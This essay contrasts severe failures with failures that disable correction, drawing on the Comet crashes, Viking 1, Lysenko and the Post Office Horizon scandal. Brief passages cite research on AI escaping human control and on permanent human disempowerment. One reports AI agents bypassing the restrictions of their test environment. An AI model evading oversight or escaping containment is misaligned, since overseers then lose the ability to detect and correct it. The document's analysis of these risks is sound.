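# Severe failures and failures that disable the capacity to correct

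## What separates a severe failure from one that disables correction?

A severe failure does great harm but leaves the means of correcting it intact. A correction-disabling failure removes or blocks the means of correcting it or later failures, whatever the size of its immediate harm. Together, these means make up the capacity to correct, which is the ability to detect a failure, attribute it to its cause, order a change and carry it out. Some disasters do great harm and also destroy the means of correction, so they count as correction-disabling. The difference matters wherever people make things safer by investigating each failure and fixing its cause, because that method works only while someone can still do both.

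### The Comet and Viking 1

In May 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service. On 10 January 1954 a Comet registered G-ALYP broke up after leaving Rome and fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), suspended its Comet services at once. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the certifying board considered every cause its members could think of and judged fire the most likely. They had no particular reason to suspect the cabin. De Havilland had put a section of it through 18,000 applications of working pressure in 1953, and its designers believed the result settled any doubt about metal fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under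 repeated loads.

The committee ordered a long list of modifications, which the certifying board's chairman said were meant "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". None of them dealt with fatigue in the fuselage, according to the FAA's case history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March, although no one had found the cause of the first crash. On 8 April a second Comet, G-ALYY, crashed near Naples, at about the same height and time after leaving Rome as the first. It killed 21 people, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, bringing the toll of the two crashes to 56.

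This time the minister withdrew the type's certificate of airworthiness, and the government gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a state research centre at Farnborough. Its director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided on 18 April to test an entire cabin. His staff put a Comet from the airline's fleet into a tank, filled both tank and cabin with water, and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate one flight after another. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin that fails in water merely splits, and engineers can see where the split began and often repair the cabin for another test. A cabin full of compressed air would have exploded like a 500 lb bomb and destroyed the evidence.

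The aircraft in the tank had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, its cabin burst at the corner of a window, and the broken edge showed fatigue. G-ALYP had made only 1,290 flights when it crashed and G-ALYY only 900, but the RAE's engineers knew that nominally identical structures under high stress can differ in life by a factor of nine. The engineers also had evidence from the wreckage. By the end of August the search had raised about 70 per cent of G-ALYP's structure, and an Italian fishing boat had brought up the piece of cabin roof where the first break occurred. The court accepted fatigue as the cause of the Elba crash. The RAE had too little wreckage from the Naples crash to give a definite opinion, though its staff thought that the same explanation appeared to fit. Finding and fixing the cause took four years, according to the Science Museum's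 *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*, and when the much-improved Comet 4 appeared, Boeing and Douglas already had the market.

The loss of Viking 1 hurt nobody. NASA, the American space agency, landed the uncrewed spacecraft on Mars on 20 July 1976 for a 90-day mission, and six years later it was still transmitting pictures and weather data. By then its batteries were wearing out, so in November 1982 engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which ran the mission, sent new instructions for charging them. They never received another signal from the lander. According to Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, the engineers worked out over the following week that they had written the charging sequence into the part of the lander's memory that held the pointing data for its main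 antenna.

The lander had arrived with two command receivers, but one had since failed, and the other worked only through the steerable main antenna. Messages in both directions therefore depended on that data, a single table of numbers used to aim the antenna. In January 1982, in case the second receiver also failed, the engineers had loaded a program that would make the lander transmit automatically after about eight weeks without a command. But those transmissions would use the same antenna, aimed with the same table.

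Engineers tried for four months to get the lander back. They calculated where the wrong numbers would have turned the antenna, transmitted at 80 kilowatts, and by February were repeating strings of 30 commands every 20 minutes. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) conceded that the laboratory probably could not restore contact. NASA attributes the loss to a faulty command from Earth. Mudgway was a little less certain, because the engineers had calculated that their signal was strong enough to get through even with the antenna misaimed, and they considered other faults as well. The overwriting is not in dispute, but nobody quite knows why every rescue attempt failed.

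The Comet investigators had several independent ways to find the cause. The fleet was grounded, they had the wreckage and a spare aircraft to test in the tank, and the manufacturer helped with the tests. The tank test and the wreckage pointed to the same weakness. The Viking engineers had one receiver and one antenna on a machine that no technician could reach, and they sent their mistake through the only channel they could have used to correct it.

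### Harm and correction vary separately

A failure can do small or great harm, and in either case it can disable the means of correction or leave them intact. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | Means of correction intact | Means of correction disabled |
|---|---|---|
| **Small immediate harm** | Operators send Viking 1 a wrong command in October 1981 and lose one transmission | Engineers overwrite Viking 1's antenna data in November 1982 and never hear from it again |
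| **Great immediate harm** | Two Comets crash in 1954 and kill 56 people; investigators find the fault and designers remove it | Lysenko's school damages Soviet farming and biology while the state silences its critics |

The first example comes from Mudgway's log of the mission. A station sent the wrong command and that day's data never arrived, but the next session, a week later, went normally. The fatal error a year later was also an operator's mistake in a string of commands to the same lander, but it affected a different part of the machine. The last cell refers to Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin backed. He rejected genetics and promoted farming methods that did not work, and the Soviet state dismissed, imprisoned and in some cases killed the scientists who could have shown why.

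The table does not rank its cells by how bad the failures are. The deaths of 56 people were far worse than the loss of contact with an old lander, and a failure that disables correction may never matter much if nothing else goes wrong afterwards. But if later errors do occur, people must live with them because they can no longer correct them. A tally of deaths or costs will therefore tend to miss failures in the upper right-hand cell, which do little measurable harm when they happen.

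### Irreversible harm and existential catastrophe

It is tempting to treat "correction-disabling" as another word for "irreversible". Death shows why that won't do. Nobody could bring back the passengers of G-ALYP, yet the inquiry into their deaths went ahead and the Comet's designers learned from it. To correct a failure is to stop it, to prevent its repetition and to repair the harm so far as anyone can. Death puts the repair out of reach and usually leaves the rest. (Usually, because the dead may include the only witness, or the one engineer who understood the machine; then the death does disable correction, by removing someone on whom it depended.)

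A society can lose its means of correction and later regain them. Lysenko's school took them away from Soviet biology while it controlled the field, but biologists regained them after his fall in the mid-1960s.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish a severe but recoverable disaster from an existential catastrophe, which permanently destroys the conditions for a viable human future. They count three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people cannot recover even if some survive, and permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may go on living in comfort. The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not estimate probabilities.

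That third outcome belongs in the upper right-hand cell of the table, on the scale of a species, because it need not involve any acute disaster and it leaves nobody able to reverse it. Existential catastrophe is in this sense the extreme case of disabled correction, in which the loss is permanent and affects everyone. It is too narrow to define the whole class, because that definition would exclude Viking 1 and Lysenko, and with them nearly all the evidence about how people lose the means of correction. Writers on AI who argue over "critical tries", attempts whose failure would prevent any further attempt, are arguing about this extreme case.

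### Degrees and levels

Few failures destroy the means of correction. The mildest way a failure can impair correction is to delay it. The wreckage off Elba lay 70 to 100 fathoms down, which slowed the investigation, and the front part of G-ALYP's cabin reached Farnborough only on 15 April, a week after the second crash. The people who let the fleet fly again did not wait for the investigation. Investigators eventually recovered far more wreckage than anyone had expected in March, but the delay means that even the Comet case did not leave correction entirely intact. How much a delay matters depends on how soon the same fault can cause another failure, and the Comet's delay of a few months was long enough for a second crash.

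A worse condition is blocked correction, in which the means to correct a failure exist but someone or something prevents their use. Soviet geneticists knew what was wrong with Lysenko's biology but could not say so and keep their posts. A block can last for decades and still end when the people who maintain it die or lose power. The capacity to correct can also be lost permanently, and the people involved can seldom tell at the time which of the two they face. JPL's engineers spent four months treating the Viking 1 lander's silence as a block that the right command might clear. Even after giving up, they planned to listen once more in May 1983 in case its automatic program was running.

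A failure can also disable correction at one level and leave it intact at the next. After the Elba crash, de Havilland's chief designer and chief structural engineer did not suspect the cabin, and their confidence in the 18,000 test loadings gave them little reason to re-examine it. The RAE, an outside body, investigated the cabin and presented its case at a public court hearing. The court also heard a rival theory from a witness who blamed the glue that held the cabin's stiffeners to its skin, and it gave its reasons for rejecting that theory. De Havilland accepted the finding, but other organisations resist correction from outside. The British Post Office spent years defending its Horizon accounting software against the branch managers it blamed for missing money, until the High Court ruled in 2019 that faults in the software could produce such shortfalls.

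Whether a failure disables correction depends on who needs to correct what. The Viking 1 lander was lost for good, but for JPL the loss was an ordinary mistake with a known cause, which it could still guard against in its next spacecraft. The higher the level at which a failure occurs, the fewer people there are above it who can step in. Lysenko's critics had no one to appeal to, because the government that would have had to overrule him was protecting him.

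### Popper and Collingridge

The philosopher Karl Popper drew a political version of this distinction in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Political theorists since Plato had asked who should rule. Popper thought this was a bad question, since any answer invites people to hand over power and hope it is used well. He asked instead how people can organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He called governments democracies if the governed can remove them without bloodshed, for example by an election, and tyrannies if the governed can remove them only by a successful revolution.

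Popper's test doesn't measure how well a government performs, so a democracy with a ruinous policy can pass it while a kind and competent dictator fails. Popper accepted both consequences. He expected everyone, including the wise, to make mistakes, and so held that people do better to put up with a bad policy they can work to change than to submit to a wise ruler they cannot remove. He also saw the weak point, which is that a majority may vote to install a tyrant. The voters would then be lawfully using their means of correction to get rid of it, much as JPL's engineers lost their command link by sending a command.

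David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, applied the argument to technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge had little faith that better forecasting would solve this dilemma. He advised decision-makers to assume they would be wrong, to prefer technologies whose errors come to light early and cost little to undo, and to keep looking for those errors after making the choice.

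In Collingridge's account, a technology becomes harder to correct each year as more people come to rely on it. The capacity to correct it can be lost gradually, without anyone silencing a critic or overwriting a file. His remedy is to choose technologies that are easy to abandon, but the easiest one to abandon may also work less well.

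## What does it take to correct a failure?

To correct a failure, people need four things: detection, attribution, authority and a remedy. Detection is learning that something has gone wrong. Attribution is establishing what or who caused it, to a standard that people with power accept. Authority is the recognised power to order a stop or a change, held by someone willing to use it. A remedy is a practical way to stop the failure, prevent its repetition and repair the harm. Nobody has shown that corrections come in exactly four parts, and real cases often blur them. But the division helps people find what is blocking a correction, because any one of the four can fail while the other three work.

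### Detection and attribution

To detect a failure, there must be a sign of trouble and someone in a position to notice it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer searches for cues to a real problem. The overseer may miss cues that are present because a screen displays them badly or too briefly, or because the overseer is badly trained or has no particular reason to look.

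People also miss failures when somebody hides the signs, as corporate fraudsters do. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that only one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, a large auditing firm, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and made existing frauds more likely to be found. Those firms faced the same fraud laws and courts as any others, but outsiders examined them more closely. The estimate is a lower bound on the hidden share, so the true detection rate may be below one-third.

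Attributing a failure to its cause requires surviving evidence, someone competent to read it and an audience prepared to accept the answer. Between the two Comet crashes, the airline could ground the fleet and the manufacturer could modify it. Only attribution was missing, because nobody knew which part was at fault. Attribution is also hard when several causes would leave the same traces. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which studies how analysts might spot AI systems that have escaped human control, notes that investigators of ordinary cyberattacks ask who is responsible, but with an AI agent they must first ask what they are looking at. It could be a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend, a system that a human attacker has taken over, normal operation in unusual conditions, or a stunt staged for commercial reasons.

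### Authority and remedy

Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers had identified the risk that cold would cause its O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, to fail. Waiting for warmer weather would have avoided the danger for the time being, and NASA's managers had the power to wait. They were under schedule pressure and launched anyway, and everyone aboard died.

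The people who check for problems often lack the authority to stop the work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the governance of advanced AI, observes that independent evaluators of AI companies can look and warn but cannot halt anything. As a better model, it offers the "andon cord" on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without being punished. It also recommends that such powers be exercised, since a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". Authority can also be lost when it is shared carelessly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI that acts in the physical world, warns that unclear handovers of control may leave each party expecting the other to act.

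Correcting a failure takes a tool that works and enough time to use it. With Viking 1, JPL's engineers lacked only the tool, because no correction could reach the lander. More often the tool exists, but using it would do too much harm. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Its managers will leave the system running even though the off switch still works.

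### Naming, blaming and claiming

The closest published parallel to this division comes from the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) distinguished three steps by which an injury becomes a legal dispute. Naming is saying to oneself that an experience has been injurious. Blaming is holding another person or organisation at fault. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, stalls or offers only part of the remedy, there is a dispute. In one of their examples, shipyard workers took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became an acknowledged lung disease, and a ground for compensation, only when they stopped taking this for granted.

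Naming is detection by the person harmed. Blaming is weaker than attribution because the injured person can do it without persuading anyone else. A worker may rightly blame his employer for decades while every official denies that the employer was responsible. Claiming is an appeal to someone with authority, and the three steps don't cover how that person responds.

Felstiner and colleagues held that most cases drop out early. Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, measured part of this process. In January 1980 their telephone survey reached about 1,000 households in each of five US federal court districts and asked about 33 kinds of problem over the previous three years, mostly with at least $1,000 at stake. About 42 per cent of households reported a grievance. People turned 71.8 per cent of grievances into claims, 62.6 per cent of claims became disputes, and 11.2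 per cent of disputes led to a court filing, so about 5 per cent of grievances reached court. For discrimination the figure was under 1 per cent, because people made claims over only 29.4 per cent of these grievances and took only 3.9 per cent of the resulting disputes to court.

Filing a court case does not in itself correct a problem, and many claims never became disputes because the other side paid. About 68 per cent of claims succeeded fully or partly, so roughly half of all grievances brought some redress. But the survey began with problems that people had already recognised, so it could not measure naming. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) raised this objection in their reply, *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, and added that the three stages are hard to tell apart.

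The boundary between detection and attribution is also unclear. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 from AI agents that were bypassing the restrictions of their test environment, but grasped its wider significance only during an audit in July. One could say that the engineers detected the failure in May and attributed it in July, or that they did not detect it until July.

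The steps also don't always come in order. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite the naming, blaming and claiming framework, calls the original version linear and stresses how people rework a grievance as they negotiate with others. The label is a little unfair, since Felstiner and colleagues themselves called the process unstable and reactive. The four components don't always come in order either. For example, a judge may use authority to order a company to hand over its files, which may then supply the evidence for attribution.

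### Observability, controllability and control

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems, has exact definitions for some of these ideas. A system is observable if an engineer can work out its complete internal state from its outputs, and controllable if the engineer can steer it to any state with the available inputs. For example, the state of a cart on a rail consists of its position and speed. A position sensor makes the cart observable, because the engineer can calculate speed from successive positions. A speed sensor alone is not enough, because two carts moving identically at different places on the rail will always give the same readings.

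A linear system with *n* state variables *x*, inputs *v* and outputs *y* has the equations *x*′ = *Ax* + *Bv* and *y* = *Cx*. The system is controllable if the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*, and observable if the observability matrix, whose rows are *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹, has rank *n*. The cart's observability matrix has the full rank of 2 with the position sensor but only rank 1 with the speed sensor.

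Observability and controllability are duals: a system is observable exactly when its dual system, built by transposing the matrices, is controllable. Because duality links two different systems, being able to observe a machine doesn't guarantee being able to steer it. People who oversee something large rarely need to know its complete state. *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2024) studies the case where an engineer wants to estimate or control only a chosen part. In that case, the ability to estimate the part implies the ability to control its counterpart in the dual system, but the reverse holds only under a further geometric condition.

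Observability covers detection and much of attribution, and controllability covers remedy. Authority has no counterpart in control theory, because a controller in an equation needs no permission to act on its readings. STAMP, an engineering model of how accidents happen, is a closer match. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes STAMP as having sensors that observe a process, a controller that decides on actions, and actuators that carry them out. The controller may also have a "process model", a representation of what it controls, and an error in that model corresponds to failed attribution.

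*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of thinking to people and institutions. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding anything that would happen without effort, such as the sunrise. A person or group in control must be able to set and change goals, and must have a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. It also needs "requisite variety", cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for enough capacity to cope with whatever happens in the environment, and the goals of its subordinate parts must fit its own.

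Control can fail at any of these points. A deadlocked parliament cannot set goals. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the false readings led to the crash. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year may be accurate and powerful enough but still leave the room freezing, because it lacks variety in time: it cannot adjust the heating as often as the temperature changes.

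The loop in this account contains all four components, but it combines attribution and authority under decision-making, so Chin and colleagues class Challenger as a bad decision. That is fair, but it obscures the fact that the engineers had the right answer without the power to act on it, which the managers held, so a better analysis of the seals would not have helped much. However, their framework also includes agreement about goals, which the four components take for granted. An office that aims only to recover money will count a wrongful demand as a success if the victim pays, and will not detect the failure.

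### The chance of correction in a year

Suppose that a failure goes on doing harm until someone corrects it. Let *d* be the chance that someone detects it in a given year. Let *a* be the chance that someone attributes it once it is detected, *u* the chance that someone with authority then orders a change, and *r* the chance that the remedy works once ordered. The chance of correction in that year is

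*p* = *d* × *a* × *u* × *r*

If a failure has the same probability *p* of being corrected each year, independently of the other years, the chance that it is corrected in year *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹*p*, and its expected duration is 1/*p* years.

With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, *p* is 0.58 and the failure lasts 1.7 years on average. If attribution alone falls from 0.8 to 0.05, as it might if someone destroyed the records, *p* drops to 0.036 and the expected duration rises to 27 years. If the failure does 10 units of harm a year, the expected total rises from 17 units to 274.

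A disaster that does 100 units of harm at once, after which investigators find and remove the cause, is far worse than the small failure with its means of correction intact. But the small failure with broken attribution does nearly three times as much harm as the disaster. In this example, the small failure does more harm than the disaster once attribution falls below about 0.14, because it is then expected to last more than ten years.

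Improving the other links does little about this. If detection, authority and remedy all became certain while attribution stayed at 0.05, the failure would still last 20 years on average. Felstiner and colleagues had a similar worry about legal reforms such as creating small claims courts and waiving court costs. These make the last step easier, so they may mostly help people who have already recognised an injury and worked out whom to blame.

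### Where the formula misleads

Multiplying the factors is valid as long as each is conditional on the one before. People go wrong when they change one factor and assume the others will stay the same. In many organisations the same body runs the system, receives the complaints, investigates them and decides what to do. If that body becomes defensive, all the factors fall together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose defensiveness halves each factor, to 0.45, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.45. An auditor who examined any one of them might call it mediocre, but *p* falls to 0.036, a sixteenth of its former value and the same as when attribution alone collapsed.

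Years are rarely independent either, since an organisation that is defensive this year will probably be defensive next year. Suppose half of all failures occur in organisations where *p* is 0.58 and half where it is 0.036. The average *p* is 0.31, which suggests that failures typically last about 3 years, but the true average is nearly 15. The formula also assumes that what happened in earlier years doesn't affect the chance of correction. In practice, complaints kept on file and stored wreckage make later attempts easier, while the deaths of witnesses and the loss of records make them harder. It isn't obvious which effect is usually larger.

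Outside investigators can greatly improve the odds of correcting a failure. If an independent investigator has a 0.3 chance each year of establishing the cause, whatever the organisation does, the annual chance of attribution rises from 0.05 to 0.335 and the expected duration falls from 27 years to about 4. The Royal Aircraft Establishment played this role for the Comet, although it depended on the navy's salvage and on an airline willing to give up an aircraft. The calculation does not apply if the organisation can withhold the evidence the investigator needs.

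The formula also uses a single number, *d*, for detection, although the people harmed and the people in charge may know different things. Sub-postmasters knew that their Horizon accounts were wrong, while the Post Office took the same shortfalls as evidence against them. The people harmed can also be the ones who do not know. Felstiner and colleagues imagine people living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer without knowing it, and suggest asking whether those responsible for the radiation have manipulated the information. For the formula to be sensible, *d* has to be the chance that news of the failure reaches someone able and willing to look for the cause.

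## How did the Post Office and Fujitsu keep Horizon's errors from being corrected?

Horizon is the accounting and sales system of the Post Office, the state-owned company responsible for Britain's post office branches. ICL, which later became part of the Japanese firm Fujitsu, built the system, and branches began using it in September 1999. Most branches are run under contract by subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed. When bugs in Horizon made money seem to be missing, the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters cover the shortfall and prosecuted many of them.

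According to the first volume of the report by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. Subpostmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had the system, but it took about twenty years for a court to establish what was wrong with it.

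### How a bug became a debt

Branches work in trading periods of four or five weeks. At the start of each, the cash in the branch should match Horizon's record of it. Horizon then records what comes in and what goes out, and at the end the subpostmaster counts the cash:

shortfall = opening cash + recorded receipts − recorded payments − cash counted

The subpostmaster can check the last term by hand, but the others are entries in a database. If one of those entries is wrong, a shortfall appears even though no money is missing.

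One documented fault, the Dalmellington bug, affected outreach branches. These are part-time counters, in village halls for example, that a subpostmaster runs with cash from a main branch. When the cash arrives, someone records it on Horizon. The bug sometimes left the screen unchanged after this step, and each further press of Enter recorded the same cash again. In October 2015 Horizon recorded one delivery of £8,000 four times, so the accounts showed £32,000 and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

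The High Court judge who ruled on the software, Fraser (2019), found in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* that this bug had gone undiscovered for five years and had affected more than 100 branches. The Post Office had corrected the accounts in 114 of 118 suspected cases, and the other four were trivial or had a different cause. Its staff could presumably do this because the main branch had its own record of the cash it sent, but they did not know about the bug. At the trial, the Post Office's barrister suggested to Jason Coyne, the claimants' computer expert, that the cause was human error. Coyne replied that it was a system defect that looked like human error, and Fraser agreed.

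Fujitsu introduced another bug in a software update it had not tested properly. When a subpostmaster cancelled a transaction, Horizon entered the cancellation twice, so cancelling a £500 payment left a £500 error in the accounts.

The usual contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any losses their assistants caused. The Post Office behaved as if they were also liable for losses nobody could explain, although the contract did not say so. When a trading period ended with a shortfall, subpostmasters could pay it at once or let the Post Office record it as a debt. Horizon had no option for disputing the figure, and a branch could not start the next period until its accounts balanced.

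Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, phoned for help 91 times before the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000. In 2007 a judge held that because he had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. Castleton, who had no lawyer and had never seen Fujitsu's fault records, lost. The order to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

### Complaints and error records

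Many subpostmasters have testified that staff on the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else had the problem. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double as she followed the helpline's instructions. A subpostmaster who saw only one branch's accounts could hardly tell whether a shortfall came from a bug, a dishonest assistant or a miscounted till. The same complaint from a hundred branches would point to the software, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could compare complaints across branches.

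The Post Office nevertheless told the High Court that subpostmasters' record-keeping was one of the safeguards against undetected errors. Fraser remarked that if subpostmasters were to help find bugs, the Post Office ought to be open with them. Even Post Office staff seem to have had trouble getting answers. Fraser's *Post Office Group Litigation* (2019), a ruling on the contracts, describes repeated attempts to explain shortfalls at Pamela Stubbs's branch, which had a good record of over two decades. Some Post Office staff had asked Fujitsu for an explanation, but the Post Office called none of them as witnesses.

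Fujitsu's support staff kept two sets of records that would have helped correct Horizon's errors. The Known Error Log described recurring faults and how to deal with them, and tickets called PEAKs tracked individual incidents. When the claimants' lawyers asked for the log, the Post Office questioned whether it existed, called it irrelevant and said it belonged to Fujitsu. The log and the tickets were central to the experts' work, and Fujitsu found thousands more log entries after the trial ended.

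The receipts and payments mismatch, a bug from 2010, shows why these records mattered. If a subpostmaster pressed certain keys in a certain order while closing a trading period, a discrepancy vanished from the branch's screen but stayed in the Post Office's central accounts. The branch seemed to balance, but the Post Office could later demand money from the subpostmaster. The bug affected about 60 branches. Notes of a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, which came out in the litigation, recorded a worry that news of the bug might affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data. In October 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey, of stealing £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her defence was that Horizon was unreliable, but nobody had told her lawyers about the bug.

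### Remote access to branch accounts

People at the same meeting discussed correcting the affected branches' accounts by writing in new figures from outside, and the notes include a warning that this could raise questions of tampering. Yet in 2015 the Post Office stated publicly that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit or remove transactions once a branch had recorded them. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team in the early 2000s, told the BBC that year that he and his colleagues had changed branch data remotely. The Post Office maintained its denial when the litigation began, then dropped it in stages as Roll and Fujitsu's own witnesses gave evidence. Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In the first version of Horizon, an insertion could look as if someone at the branch had made it.

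There is little sign that Fujitsu's staff caused most of the shortfalls. But the cases against subpostmasters relied on the claim that only people at the branch could have altered its accounts, so one of them must have taken the money or made the mistake. Fujitsu's staff could also alter the accounts remotely, so this reasoning was unsound even where they had not done so.

### Victim, investigator and prosecutor

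In England and Wales, a company can bring its own criminal prosecutions. The Post Office did so in the Horizon cases until the autumn of 2013. It was the supposed victim, its employees investigated, and its lawyers decided whom to charge. An outsider might have asked whether any money was missing. In Hamilton's case, the Post Office's investigator reported finding no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with theft anyway. Its lawyers refused to accept a plea that blamed the computer, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

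Many defendants took such a deal, Williams explains, because most barristers would have told them that a conviction for theft would probably mean prison, while a plea to false accounting would probably mean a suspended or community sentence. Some had in fact signed accounts they knew to be wrong, because Horizon showed a false shortfall and they could not otherwise keep the branch open. A guilty plea meant that no court examined the software, and the Post Office could then cite the conviction as further proof that Horizon worked.

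Between 50 and 60 of the people prosecuted were not convicted, many because of a judge's direction. The Post Office's power to prosecute does not explain the whole affair, because separate prosecuting authorities brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. An independent prosecutor is a weak safeguard if all the evidence comes from the accuser. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, these authorities also relied on Horizon's data, and continued to do so for some years after the Post Office had stopped.

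### The presumption that computers work

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could use a computer record only if they showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission for England and Wales recommended repealing the section. It thought the test was impractical for complex systems, and it relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from wrong data being entered. Parliament's repeal of the section took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts then applied an older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

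Horizon's bugs were often hard to notice and not caused by typing mistakes. Defendants could in principle rebut the presumption, but the evidence they needed was in Fujitsu's records, and a court would order disclosure only if they gave some reason to think the records would help. Castleton and Misra both faced this circular problem.

It is hard to say how much difference the repeal of section 69 made. The old test was not demanding. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly, and Fujitsu would presumably have supplied a witness to say the same of Horizon. But a witness would have had to say so in each contested case, and a defence lawyer could have asked how the witness knew.

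Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the subpostmasters, and other lawyers and computer scientists have proposed a two-stage test. Anyone relying on computer evidence would first hand over known bugs, audit results and the record of how the operator handled error reports. If these raised concerns, that party would then have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. One difficulty is that a rule strict enough for Horizon could also require an expert witness for every breathalyser reading or text message.

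### From the Clarke advice to the attempt to remove the judge

In 2012, under pressure from MPs, the Post Office appointed Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to investigate Horizon. In its interim report in July 2013, the firm disclosed two bugs that had affected 76 branches, but said it had so far found no system-wide problems. A week later Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, gave it formal written advice. He believed that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in earlier cases had known of bugs and had not told the courts. He advised the Post Office never to use the engineer as an expert again, and thought the Post Office had breached its own duties as a prosecutor.

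In August Clarke wrote a second advice. On his recommendation, the Post Office had set up weekly calls for staff to pool reports of problems with Horizon. Clarke had now heard that someone had ordered the minutes of the calls to be shredded, and he warned that destroying such material could be a serious offence. His first advice led the Post Office to have past cases reviewed and to send some convicted people Second Sight's interim report. But the same firm that had prosecuted carried out the review, and lawyers for the convicted first saw Clarke's advice in November 2020, more than seven years after he wrote it. The Inquiry has not yet published its findings on who was responsible for that.

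Second Sight went on to examine individual cases for a mediation scheme to which about 150 subpostmasters had applied. In December 2014 the MPs who had supported the scheme withdrew their backing. The following March the Post Office shut down the working group that oversaw it, a day before a potentially damaging report from Second Sight was due, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. The report still came out in April and criticised the Post Office for taking legal action without first investigating the shortfalls. The Post Office did not have to respond to it, and had already closed the group that would have received it.

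The subpostmasters sued the Post Office. *Judgment (No.2)* (Fraser, 2018) records that in October 2018 the Post Office tried to have part of their evidence struck out, and failed. On 15 March 2019 the judge, Fraser, ruled largely for the subpostmasters on the contracts. Six days later, in the middle of the next trial, which was about the software, the Post Office applied to have him removed on the ground that his ruling gave an appearance of bias. Fraser refused, and on 9 May a Court of Appeal judge refused permission to appeal. If the Post Office had succeeded, the software trial would have had to start again under a new judge.

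The application delayed the computer experts' evidence until June, which was costly for claimants who depended on a commercial funder to pay their lawyers. Alan Bates, the former subpostmaster who led them, has since accused the Post Office of trying to make the victims run out of money.

### What restored correction

In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly told the stories of seven subpostmasters. The article showed readers with the same problem that they were not alone, though it did not prove anything about the software. Bates and others formed a campaign group that year, and by 2017 they had brought a group action, which grew to 555 claimants. Together they could attract a funder and ask the court for Fujitsu's records. Castleton had managed neither on his own.

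The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, argued from averages that bugs were very unlikely to explain much of any claimant's loss because they had affected so few branches. Fraser rejected this argument partly because the claimants were not a random sample of subpostmasters. They had joined the case because they had shortfalls they couldn't explain.

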